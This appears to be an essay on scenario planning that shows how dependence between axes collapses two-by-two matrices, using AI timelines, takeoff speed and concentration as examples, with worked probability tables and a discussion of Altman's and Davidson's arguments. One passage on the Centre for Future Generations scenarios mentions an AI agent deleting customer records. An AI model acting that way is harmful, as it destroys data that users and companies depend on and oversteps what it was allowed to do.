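# Dependence between the axes of AI scenarios, and how it collapses two-by-two matrices

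## The two-by-two matrix and the demand for independent axes

Scenario planners prepare for a future that nobody can forecast by writing several accounts of how events might turn out and asking how a policy or investment would fare in each. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* defines a scenario as a "consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality" that bears on a policy debate. It traces the formal use of the word to the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, defined states of the world in which to place rival weapons systems and military strategies. A scenario need not be the most likely outcome, but it must be credible and differ enough from the others in the set to test a plan in a different way.

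The most common way to produce a set of scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. Planners choose two uncertainties as the axes and name two opposed end states for each. The four combinations of end states form the cells, and each cell becomes one scenario. Scenario builders often apply this method to artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by crossing the speed of progress with the number of developers who share in it. The method works as intended only if the two uncertainties can vary independently, but many of the main uncertainties about AI depend on each other.

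Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, credit Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell with creating the matrix in the 1970s. Former Shell employees later founded a consultancy, the Global Business Network, and two of them spread the method through popular books. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, instead name the futurist Jay Ogilvy as its developer. Consultants came to use the matrix as their default, although the literature contains at least 23 distinct approaches to scenario planning. A major reason was that managers had less time and strategy departments had less money in the 1980s, and a matrix was quick and cheap to produce.

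### How planners build a matrix

In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023) describe a typical version in eight stages, using the example of an invented company that mines rare-earth metals for electric car batteries. The planners first set the question, here the company's value in five years. They then list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer, such as electricity prices, charging stations and other forms of transport. Next, they group causally related forces into clusters and draw each cluster as a diagram of causes and effects that ends in a single outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold.

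For each of the most important clusters, the planners write down the two most extreme outcomes they find plausible. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and keep the top two. In the example, these are car sales, with extremes of 20 million and 100 million, and the interest rate, with extremes of minus 2% and 15%. Crossing the two pairs of extremes gives four cells. The planners sketch each cell, then write a narrative describing that world and how it came about.

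Ranking the factors takes most of the judgement. The Center for Scenario Planning's *Impact/Uncertainty Grid* scores each factor from one to ten for impact and for uncertainty, then plots the results. Factors that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and the axes come from these. A factor with a large impact but a fairly certain course is a trend. It does not distinguish one scenario from another, so it belongs in the background of all four. Factors with little impact are secondary.

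One example is the Delta scenarios, which the Dutch research institute Deltares and its partners published in 2013 to look ahead to 2050 and 2100. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues, 2019) describes how the builders crossed economic growth (high or low) with climate change (rapid or slow) and named the four resulting scenarios Busy, Steam, Rest and Warm. The scenarios also include population, energy and European climate policy, but a builder who follows this method sets such forces in whatever direction fits the two axes. Dammers and colleagues point out that seven driving forces, each of which can rise or fall, allow 128 combinations. The choice of axes determines which four of these the matrix keeps.

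### Why the axes should be independent

Guides to scenario planning commonly require the two axes to be independent. Nova (2006), in *How to build foresight scenarios*, quotes instructions to reduce the whole list of uncertainties to "two orthogonal axes". Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in a step-by-step guide for its teams, asks for two independent drivers, meaning ones that do not overlap in scope or effects. The consultancy Mutomorro explains in its *Free 2×2 Scenario Matrix template* that if one uncertainty drives the other, the four quadrants will not differ meaningfully.

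Futuribles, in *Scenario Building*, describes the matrix's usual purpose as testing whether a policy direction is robust within a range of environments. Each cell is one test, so the four cells are worth building only if each could occur and differs from the rest. A cell that could never occur doesn't test the policy against a real possibility, and may lead planners to spend money on a danger that does not exist. A cell that calls for the same decisions as its neighbour repeats a test.

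If a haulage firm crosses the price of oil with the price of diesel, it gets a matrix with four corners but, in practice, only two scenarios, because both axes represent the same uncertainty. Diesel is made from oil, so without an enormous tax or subsidy, nobody can tell a credible story about the two corners where one price is high while the other stays low for years. Hardly anyone would make this mistake with oil and diesel, but it is much easier to make with less familiar drivers, because the diagram looks the same whether or not the axes are independent.

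None of these guides gives a threshold for how independent the axes must be. Two axes are statistically independent when knowing the state of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. A planner in Shell's tradition can hardly require this, because Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work of the 1970s and 1980s. As Derbyshire and colleagues recount, Shell's objection was that probabilities assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for the distant future. Such a planner can still apply a weaker test, that each end state of one axis must remain credible alongside each end state of the other. There is a good argument for requiring no more than this, since an unlikely cell may be the most useful of the four because nobody has prepared for it. But that argument doesn't justify keeping a cell that has no credible path at all, or one that adds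 no new decision.

The Delta scenarios come close to meeting even the stricter demand. Economic growth in the Netherlands has almost no effect on the world's climate, so Dutch water managers could plausibly face rapid warming in either a rich country or a poor one. The axes are still somewhat linked, because the Dutch economy is more likely to boom when the world economy does, and a booming world economy emits more carbon. The link would be much stronger in a matrix for the whole planet.

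### How the ranking step favours coupled drivers

The usual procedure for choosing axes makes independent ones harder to get. In its guide, UNDP asks for two independent drivers, but it also tells teams to consider which drivers are interdependent or have cascading effects on other forces. It adds that drivers with many interdependencies are often high-impact and may bring more uncertainty. Its example is climate change, which scores high for impact because it affects migration, agriculture, health and urban development.

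The two pieces of advice do not strictly contradict each other, because a driver can have many links to the rest of the list and none to the driver that shares the matrix with it. But the more links a driver has, the less likely this is. If one driver in a list of ten has causal links with six of the other nine, a partner picked at random will be linked to it two times in three, compared with two times in nine for a driver with only two links. Teams also pick the partner by the same scores rather than at random, so it too will tend to have many links. Ranking drivers by impact and uncertainty and taking the top two therefore favours coupled axes, where the state of one changes what is possible or likely on the other.

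The clustering stage that Derbyshire and colleagues describe offers some protection against dependent axes. If planners put causally related forces into one cluster before they rank anything, two closely related forces cannot end up on different axes. However, links between clusters remain, and the mining example contains one. An interest rate of 15% would hold down sales of electric cars, because many people borrow to buy a car and carmakers borrow to build factories. The cell that combines that rate with 100 million sales therefore needs a special explanation that the other cells do not. The example is artificial and serves a different point in the paper, about how to measure uncertainty, but it still shows that planners can easily miss a link even when they follow a careful procedure.

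Derbyshire and colleagues' proposal on measurement may make the difficulty slightly worse. They suggest that planners rank factors by what the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight, roughly the amount of evidence behind a judgement, and build the matrix from the important factors with the lowest weight. This is a sensible way to look for real ignorance, but planners who choose the two factors they know least about will probably also know little about how one affects the other.

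Other workshops rely on a rougher safeguard. Facilitators who use the UK government's worksheet *Scenarios* start with at least ten critical uncertainties, sort them into two categories, such as technological and social, and have participants vote for one axis from each. This stage takes 45 to 60 minutes, and participants never check whether one winning axis drives the other. Drawing from two categories prevents the oil-and-diesel mistake, but an axis in one category can still drive an axis in the other, since technologies often have social effects.

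The wording of the end states can also create dependence. UNDP suggests "Rapid, equitable adoption" and "Slow, uneven adoption" as the two ends of an axis for the pace of AI adoption. These labels combine two uncertainties, how fast people take up AI and how evenly, so the axis leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, which many people would consider a serious possibility. If a team crossed this axis with social cohesion, UNDP's other sample driver, one axis would include equity and the other would measure one of its likely consequences.

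### Different uses of the same axes

The harm done by dependence between the axes also varies with what planners want from the matrix, and planners disagree about that. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) contrast two interpretations, "grid" and "frames", and find both within the same school of scenario planning, which judges scenarios by plausibility. They argue that the method's apparent simplicity is attractive but partly deceptive.

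Taken literally, "grid" and "frame" imply different requirements for the axes. A grid is a system of coordinates, so any future should have a position on it and every corner should be reachable, which makes independence close to essential. A frame is a way of looking at a situation, so the axes need only produce four viewpoints that bring out different things. A planner who treats the cells as frames could therefore accept a moderate link between the axes, and an unlikely cell would matter less than it would in a grid. Two cells that reveal the same thing would still be about as much of a problem, because one of them would be redundant.

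Planners at work show the same disagreement. For *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) spent two years doing ethnographic research on professional futurists who constructed and applied scenario axes at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. They found that the futurists understood the axes in three different ways, as a backbone, a building scaffold and a foundation. They did not see the axes bring divergent views of the future into line, as they are supposed to in theory. The study covered only one institute in one country, but its subjects were full-time professionals, and volunteers in a one-day workshop seem unlikely to do better.

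Dammers and colleagues, who include van 't Klooster and write for the agency that absorbed the institute, have since recommended treating the axes as scaffolding that builders can remove once the scenarios are complete. They recommend this because people argue at length over the choice of axes and find them restrictive. But removing the axes does not undo their effect. The builders wrote each story to fill a particular cell, and if no credible path led to that cell, the story still lacks one.

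### Speed and concentration as a running example

Discussing a matrix about AI requires a few terms. The frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their developers. Concentration is the degree to which one or a few developers or states hold frontier capability. Its opposite is multipolarity, in which several independent actors hold roughly comparable capability. Takeoff is the transition, fast or slow, from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and nobody knows how difficult this will be for very advanced systems.

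Crossing the speed of AI progress with the concentration of frontier capability gives the following four cells.

| | Concentrated capability | Dispersed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | *Fast and concentrated*: within a few years, one or a few developers or states have systems far beyond everyone else's | *Fast and dispersed*: capability climbs just as steeply, and several independent actors keep pace with one another |
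| Slow progress | *Slow and concentrated*: gains arrive over decades, and a few actors keep control of the frontier throughout | *Slow and dispersed*: gains arrive over decades, and comparable systems are available from many sources |

The matrix is appealing because each cell would present a government with a different problem. In the first, it would worry about the power of a handful of actors and have very little time to act. In the second, it would have to get many rivals to agree on safety rules while they race. The third looks like a problem for competition law, and the fourth leaves room for ordinary regulation, with years to correct mistakes. The axes would also rank well, since both have a large impact, experts disagree about both, and one is technological while the other is at least partly social. A workshop could follow the usual steps faithfully and arrive at this matrix without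 anyone asking whether a developer that enters a fast takeoff six months ahead would still have rivals at the end.

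## Kinds of dependence between AI uncertainties

A planner who avoids probabilities can still check that every combination of end states is possible, but this establishes only that the axes are logically independent. Probabilistic independence is stricter, because the probability of each combination must equal the product of the separate probabilities. For an end state A on one axis and an end state B on the other, this means

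P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a team builds a two-by-two matrix from the speed of AI progress and the concentration of capability. It gives fast progress and concentrated capability a 50% chance each, but gives concentration an 80% chance if progress is fast. The fast and concentrated cell then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, instead of the 25% it would have if the axes were independent. Fast and dispersed gets 10%. Since each end state must total 50%, slow and concentrated gets 10% and slow and dispersed gets 40%. The team considers all four cells possible, so the axes are logically independent, but they are probabilistically dependent.

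Axes that fail the logical test for independence also fail the probabilistic test, as long as both axes are uncertain. An impossible cell has a probability of zero, but if the axes were independent, its probability would be the product of two probabilities above zero, which can't be zero.

Probabilistic dependence also works in both directions, even when causation does not. If fast progress makes concentration more likely, then learning that a few developers control frontier AI makes it more likely that progress was fast. A table of probabilities therefore cannot show why two axes are linked, which whoever builds the matrix needs to know to choose the right remedy.

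### Six sources of dependence

Two axes may overlap in definition. A builder could define takeoff as the years it takes for annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 30%, then cross it with sudden or gradual economic disruption. Both axes would measure much the same thing. Rewording them to separate the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its impact, as Tom Davidson does in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), fixes this. He guesses that the share of cognitive tasks AI can do could rise from 20% to 100% in about three years. If the systems are aligned, he expects businesses to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. With the axes reworded this way, a builder can tell a credible story about fast capability growth and gradual disruption.

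One axis can also cause the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates compute, the computing power that developers use, to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. A scenario builder who uses both as axes therefore needs to explain how capability could rise rapidly in the cell where compute stagnates. It is usually better to keep the cause as an axis and replace the effect with something the cause does not determine, such as who gets access to the resulting systems.

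Two axes can be dependent because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. For example, progress in chips and progress in algorithms might both depend on how enthusiastic investors are about AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that investors are enthusiastic. If they are, each kind of progress has an 80% chance of being fast; if they are not, each has a 20% chance. If nothing else connects the two, both will be fast in 34% of cases (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 25% if they were independent. The scenario builder should use investor enthusiasm as one axis, treat progress in chips and algorithms as consequences of it, and use the other axis for something it does not affect.

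Feedback occurs when each axis drives the other. Better AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, and faster research produces better systems. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that such automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If a matrix crosses the speed of progress with the automation of research, its mixed cells may describe a passing stage rather than a lasting state. A single axis for whether the feedback loop takes hold or stalls would replace both.

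Sometimes one axis describes how people respond to what happens on the other. Davidson's model includes such a response, which he calls "wake up". Once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, investors grasp its potential, and human labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%. A scenario builder whose axis is a response should ask what triggers it, who has to notice the trigger and how long they take to act. An axis of "high or low investment" depends heavily on how capable AI has become, whereas one of "quick or slow to invest on the same evidence" can vary more freely. Government responses to alignment difficulty raise the same issue.

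Finally, the axes can become linked because the scenarios all cover the same fixed period. For example, a set of scenarios might end in 2040, with human-level AI arriving in 2028 or 2038 and takeoff lasting one year or ten. A ten-year takeoff that begins in 2038 runs until 2048, so the builder must either end the story before takeoff is complete or make takeoff faster. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, a commenter points out that if someone fixes the date when takeoff ends, a later start automatically makes it faster, but that no such date is fixed in reality. The builder can avoid this link by lengthening the period, or by defining the takeoff axis by the pace of change in 2040 rather than by a completed takeoff.

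### OpenAI's matrix of timelines and takeoff

Several of these sources can affect the same pair of axes, and can do so in opposite directions. One example is the pair in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He crossed timelines, meaning whether AGI arrives soon or far in the future, with the speed of takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors.

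Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines and slow takeoff were the safest cell. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment and gives everyone else more time to adapt. Although long timelines would seem to provide even more time, Altman justified the preference for short ones by linking the axes. He thought that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because they leave a smaller "compute overhang", and that they also make coordination easier.

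A compute overhang is computing power that exists but that AI developers have not yet put to use. Altman did not spell out the argument, but it seems to need these premises:

1. The world's supply of computing power keeps growing whether or not anyone has built AGI.
2. The later AGI arrives, the more computing power is available that its developers have not yet used.
3. Developers with AGI can bring that computing power into service quickly.
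4. The additional computing power soon makes their systems much more capable.

Supply will probably keep growing, although demand from AI developers now drives much of the growth, so a slowdown in AI would slow supply too. Davidson's report gives some support to the last two premises. He expects developers with AGI could run enough copies of it to multiply the labour in AI software research more than tenfold, and that superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year. He acknowledges that expensive experiments or training runs lasting several months could slow progress.

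It is harder to say whether late AGI would leave more computing power unused. A reader in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, objected that this overhang is largest when timelines are very short, because developers have not yet pushed their use of compute to the limit. Another replied that Altman probably had a delay in mind, and that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

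One reader is describing the room to enlarge the biggest training run, and the other is describing the computing power available to run AGI once it has been trained. Davidson's estimates suggest that these change in opposite directions over time. When he wrote, he thought developers could raise the share of the world's computing power used in the largest training run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but he expected that room to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. On this measure, early AGI comes with more overhang. But the computing power for running AI systems keeps growing. If nobody can train AGI by about 2035, Davidson expects there will be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best systems of that time. On that measure, the overhang grows with delay, as Altman's argument requires.

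### Testing the link against Davidson's model

Davidson's model measures progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The length of takeoff is roughly this gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

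In the model, the difficulty of AGI affects both timelines and takeoff speed. If AGI needs less compute to train, it arrives earlier. The gap also tends to be smaller, because it cannot exceed the distance in compute between today's largest training run and AGI. Developers cross the gap faster because the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and they can raise that share quickly. This last argument also concerns unused computing power, but it links short timelines to fast takeoff, the opposite of what Altman claimed.

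Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In the median results, AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks by 2043, after a takeoff of 2.9 years. When he made the median training requirement 100,000 times lower, the median date changed to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

Davidson's definition of takeoff explains part of this pattern. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, and he also uses that end point as the arrival date for timelines. If the start stays fixed, a shorter takeoff therefore means an earlier arrival, so the two axes overlap by definition. Altman avoids this overlap because his takeoff starts when AGI arrives. The overlap doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Subtracting the median length of takeoff from the median arrival date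 gives a rough estimate of when takeoff starts, which is about 2040 in the main simulations and 2032 in the others, so an earlier start still goes with a faster takeoff.

The sign changes when Davidson holds the difficulty of AGI fixed. A larger gap then means that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks arrives long before AGI and has more time to speed up research, so takeoff is slower but AGI arrives sooner. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years, which implies that takeoff begins about five years later. Altman also links short timelines to slow takeoff, but for a different reason. In Davidson's model, the link comes from weaker AI systems helping researchers and has little to do with unused computing power.

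Davidson notes another point in Altman's favour. If AGI turns out to need very little compute to train, developers may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. AGI that arrived very early for this reason could take longer to lead to superintelligence. This concerns the period after AGI, which is what Altman meant by takeoff, whereas most of Davidson's results concern the years before it.

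### Later models and the sign of the link

Newer data suggests that Davidson's dates for AGI were too late. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a revision of his model, puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. With new data on compute and algorithms, the model's median date for AGI falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Faster growth brings AGI closer, but Davidson's reason for expecting easier AGI to come both earlier and faster still holds.

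The AI Futures model, which its developers published in December 2025 and corrected in January 2026, extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It then simulates how quickly AI research speeds up once AI does the coding and, later, chooses the experiments. In 17% of the simulations, AI's improving judgement about research is enough to make each doubling of the speed-up take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations where AI surpasses the best human coders in 2027, the share is 35%. So short timelines go with fast takeoff in this model too. The developers sort the simulations by a milestone near the start of takeoff, which avoids the overlap in Davidson's definitions.

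They give two reasons for the pattern. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, which makes them common causes. The developers also specified in advance that the parameters for improvement in coding and in research judgement should be correlated. The second reason weakens the result as evidence, because the result partly reflects a link that the developers assumed.

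Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, is not sure the model's sign is right. He partly expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed will use it inefficiently. This is close to Altman's argument. Kokotajlo presents it as a doubt he wants to think through, and he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

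Altman's appeal to coordination suggests another possible link, between timelines and coordination. If a few companies lead now and many companies and states will compete later, it may be easier to agree on a slowdown soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* partly supports the idea that delay changes who is in charge, since it holds that authoritarian countries are likely to control more of the future if timelines are long. But a developer that hurries may also provoke its rivals. One reader in the LessWrong thread thought the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. This seems a serious weakness in Altman's argument, because a slowdown is harder to agree on when a race has shortened timelines.

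In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the article behind the LessWrong discussion of fixed end dates, Garrison Lovely pointed out that Altman later sought to expand AI chip production, which would add to the computing power that his essay treated as a danger. Altman's conduct shows that shortening timelines and limiting the overhang are separate choices, and that a company can shorten timelines while adding to the overhang, though it doesn't show that his argument was wrong.

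These sources disagree about the sign of the link. The two models associate early AGI with fast takeoff overall, while Altman's essay and Kokotajlo's doubt support the opposite link. Some of this disagreement comes from the difference between observing early AGI and causing it. Someone who learns that AGI has arrived early has evidence that it was easy to build, and therefore that takeoff may be fast. A company that makes AGI arrive early by spending more does not make it easier to build, and leaves less time for computing power to accumulate. Altman's argument is more plausible as a claim about the effect of a company's decision to hurry.

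A scenario matrix sorts futures by what happens in them, whatever the cause, so the difficulty of AGI matters a great deal. A builder who follows Davidson would expect short timelines with slow takeoff, the cell that Altman called safest, to be less likely than independence implies. A builder who follows Altman would expect it to be more likely than that. Using the difficulty of AGI as an axis would at least make that cause explicit, and the builder could then consider separately how much computing power developers would have left unused.

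### Correlation among experts' opinions

Scenario builders who cannot measure a link between two events often ask experts instead, but correlated answers do not necessarily mean that the events are linked. Suppose half the experts in a survey give fast progress a 90% chance and concentrated capability a 90% chance, and the other half give each a 10% chance. Every expert regards the two questions as unrelated, so members of the first group put the chance of both at 81% and members of the second put it at 1%. The average answer is 50% for fast progress, 50% for concentrated capability and 41% for both together. Independence would give 25% for both, so the averages show a strong link that none of the experts believes in.

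The arithmetic is the same as for chips and algorithms, except that the common cause is the experts' group instead of investment. Whether the builder should take the link seriously depends on why each group holds its combination of views. The first group may believe that AI will soon automate AI research and infer both of its answers from that. A builder who is unsure about automation then has a good reason to link the axes, because the same fact would settle both. But the members may instead agree because they work at the same companies and read the same essays, in which case the correlation is mostly a fact about the experts.

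The link in Altman's essay could have either explanation. He attributed the preference for short timelines and slow takeoff to "many of us", meaning people at a company that was already trying to build AGI. One LessWrong reader suspected that the argument rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway. That suspicion is a reason not to count each OpenAI employee who accepts the argument as separate evidence for the link, though it is not evidence against the argument itself.

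The wording of questions can also make experts' answers correlated even if the milestones are not. The AI Futures developers cite a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. If wording can move a median by almost 70 years, experts who interpret the same question differently could easily give very different dates. Someone who takes "human-level" to mean better than people at everything will tend to give late dates for every milestone, and someone with a looser reading will tend to give early ones.

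Running a simulation does not remove the problem, because the modeller's opinions can influence the settings. Davidson assumed a moderate correlation between the training requirements for AGI and the size of the gap that developers cross during takeoff. In a note to the same report, he says he thinks he overestimated the correlations between his inputs, which would make extreme outcomes too common in his results.

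## Implausible cells and redundant cells

A cell in a two-by-two matrix is implausible if nobody can tell a credible story of how its end states come about together within the time horizon. A cell is redundant if its story is credible but calls for the same decisions as another cell. In both cases the matrix partly collapses, leaving planners with fewer than four useful scenarios.

Implausible cells always come from dependence, but redundant cells can appear even when the axes are completely independent.

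### Cell probabilities when both axes are even bets

The correlation between two yes/no variables, phi, measures how far dependence moves probability from some cells to others. It equals 0 when the variables are independent and 1 when they always match. For an end state A on one axis and B on the other,

phi = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

If each end of both axes has a 50% chance, the denominator in the formula for phi is 0.25. Two cells then have a probability of 0.25 + phi/4, and the other two have 0.25 − phi/4. If fast progress makes concentration more likely, the "fast and concentrated" and "slow and dispersed" cells are the more likely ones.

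Ecologists can summarise such a set of probabilities in one number. A forest with ten tree species is not very diverse if nearly every tree is an oak, so Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, convert measures of diversity into the number of equally common species that would give the same result. The version they consider most useful is based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For a matrix, this version gives the effective number of cells, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits.

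| Phi | Each favoured cell | Each other cell | Chance of concentration if progress is fast | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 80% | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5% | 90% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 2.4 |

The row for a phi of 0.8 works as follows:

1. Phi/4 is 0.2, so the cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.
2. Each cell adds its probability times log₂(1/probability) to the entropy. For a cell at 0.45 this is 0.45 × 1.152, or 0.518 bits. For a cell at 0.05 it is 0.05 × 4.322, or 0.216 bits.
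3. The four cells together give 2 × 0.518 + 2 × 0.216, or about 1.47 bits.
4. Two to the power of 1.47 is about 2.8.

The team is then about as unsure which cell will occur as if it faced slightly fewer than three equally likely ones. A weak correlation reduces this effective number only a little. If chips and algorithms both depend on investors' enthusiasm, as in the earlier example, phi is 0.36 and the effective number is still 3.7. The number falls faster as the correlation rises, and at a phi of 1 only two cells remain, so one axis would be enough to tell them apart.

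None of the cells in the table is implausible on these numbers alone. An outcome with a 2.5% chance is unlikely, but there may be a credible path to it. In Jost and González-Oreja's general formula, [Σpᵠ]^(1/(1−q)), the user's choice of q determines how much rare species, or here unlikely cells, count. Setting q to 0 counts every cell with a probability above zero, which gives 4 in every row. A planner who refuses to use probabilities is in effect counting this way. The table uses the limit as q approaches 1. Setting q to 2 gives unlikely cells even less weight and reduces the 2.8 to 2.4.

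### How a moderate correlation can empty a cell

Phi can be misleading when the odds on the two axes are unequal, and they are rarely equal. Suppose a team gives fast progress a 30% chance and concentration a 60% chance, and believes that every fast future is concentrated.

| | Concentrated | Dispersed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Slow | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

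If the axes were independent, "fast and concentrated" would have a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Phi is therefore (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is 0.12 / 0.2245, or 0.53. With even odds on both axes, a phi of 0.53 would leave about 12% in each of the two less likely cells, but here "fast and dispersed" has a probability of zero.

Phi is only moderate because concentration is twice as likely as fast progress. Even if fast progress always leads to concentration, half of the concentrated futures must have slow progress, which weakens the correlation. With these probabilities, phi can't exceed 0.53.

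*Correlation uncertainty* (2025) describes the set of possible correlations in the general case as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and identifies its corners as "maximally zero" probability measures. For a two-by-two matrix with fixed odds on each axis, the shape is a line segment. In this example, "fast and dispersed" is empty at one end and "fast and concentrated" is empty at the other. Dependence as strong as the odds allow always empties at least one cell, even if phi is modest.

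The effective number of cells is a weak warning sign too. It is 3.0 in this example, but it would be only 3.6 if the axes were independent, since uneven odds make some cells less likely even without dependence. A builder learns more by asking what share of the fast futures are dispersed. If that share is 5% rather than zero, phi is only 0.47, even though the fast, dispersed cell has a probability of just 1.5%.

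### Cells that call for the same decisions

An axis can also stop mattering at one end of the other axis. For example, the first axis of a matrix might be whether AI progress stalls well short of autonomous systems, and the second whether researchers learn to align superhuman systems. If progress continues, a government would want very different rules depending on whether alignment is solved, but if progress stalls, there are no superhuman systems to align, so the second axis changes few of the government's decisions.

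Suppose the two axes are independent and each end state has a 50% chance. Every cell then has a probability of 25%, phi is 0 and the effective number of cells is 4, so a check for correlation would show no problem. But the government would respond in much the same way in both of the stalled cells. If it counts them as one cell with a probability of 50%, the effective number drops to 2.8, about what it would be with a correlation of 0.8.

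The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made a similar judgement when it built AI scenarios for policymakers. It reasoned that if AI never becomes able to at least triple the speed of AI research, systems are less likely to become highly capable and act autonomously. Finding an alignment method that still works when humans can no longer give accurate feedback would then be "a less critical concern". Alignment would still matter, because a company whose AI agent deletes customer records has an alignment problem even if the agent is far from superhuman. The cells are redundant only because the axis is about superhuman systems.

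### How redundancy depends on who is deciding

People who agree on the facts should agree on whether a cell is implausible, but they can still disagree about whether it is redundant, because they may have different decisions to make.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives a simplified example set in 1972 and based on the oil embargo of the following year. One axis is whether the oil producers' cartel stays united, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. In the model, only a united cartel can keep an embargo in force. An importing country that cares only about an embargo therefore has the same decisions to make in both cells with a divided cartel. Those two cells are very different for Egypt and Israel, which would be at war with each other in one of them.

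Abdelwahed and colleagues write out only two of the four outcomes, because they think an analyst would find the others less insightful. One of the omitted outcomes, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was Shell's projection at the time. So a cell can be a poor use of a planner's time even if most people expect it to happen.

Whether two climate scenarios are redundant also depends on who uses them. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* from the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, suggests that climate modellers may want scenarios that cover the range of cumulative emissions, while adaptation researchers may need several scenarios with similar emissions but different social and economic conditions. A modeller could treat those as one scenario, but an adaptation researcher needs to keep them separate because rich and poor countries have very different means of coping with the same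 flood.

For a labour ministry, the matrix of speed and concentration might contain only two distinct scenarios. If AI displaces large numbers of workers within a few years, the ministry needs retraining programmes and income support quickly, whether the systems come from one developer or ten. A competition authority could not ignore the number of developers, because market concentration is its responsibility.

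*The Scenario Culture* (2019) raises the question of whether builders should design scenarios with a specific decision in mind. A builder who does so can tell which cells are redundant. Redundancy is much harder to judge in a set published for anyone to use, because the difference between two cells that look alike to the builder may matter a great deal to some reader.

Consultants sometimes test for redundancy by checking whether the draft stories for different quadrants sound similar. Serious Insights' *Scenario planning how to test scenarios* advises that if they do, the matrix is probably a throwaway. This test will catch the worst cases, but a good writer can make two stories sound very different even though a ministry would respond to both with the same policy.

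### The case for dropping unlikely cells

Planners can agree to discard a cell with no credible path to it and to merge cells that call for the same decisions. They disagree about cells that are credible and distinct but unlikely.

One reason to drop implausible cells is that time is limited. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a workshop produces only three to five narratives, so one wasted story takes up a fifth to a third of the set. Unlikely stories may also damage the planners' credibility, since a minister who finds one of four scenarios far-fetched has some reason to question the other three.

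Climate adaptation researchers make the strongest version of this argument. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* starts from the premise that planners with limited resources would benefit from fully probabilistic risk assessments, and that these require probabilities for the scenarios. It estimates the scenarios' relative likelihoods by comparing the emissions each one implies with those in a large set of simulations. A town that can afford either a higher sea wall or a new hospital can't prepare equally for every level of warming, and if experts refuse to say which levels are likely, the town council has to guess.

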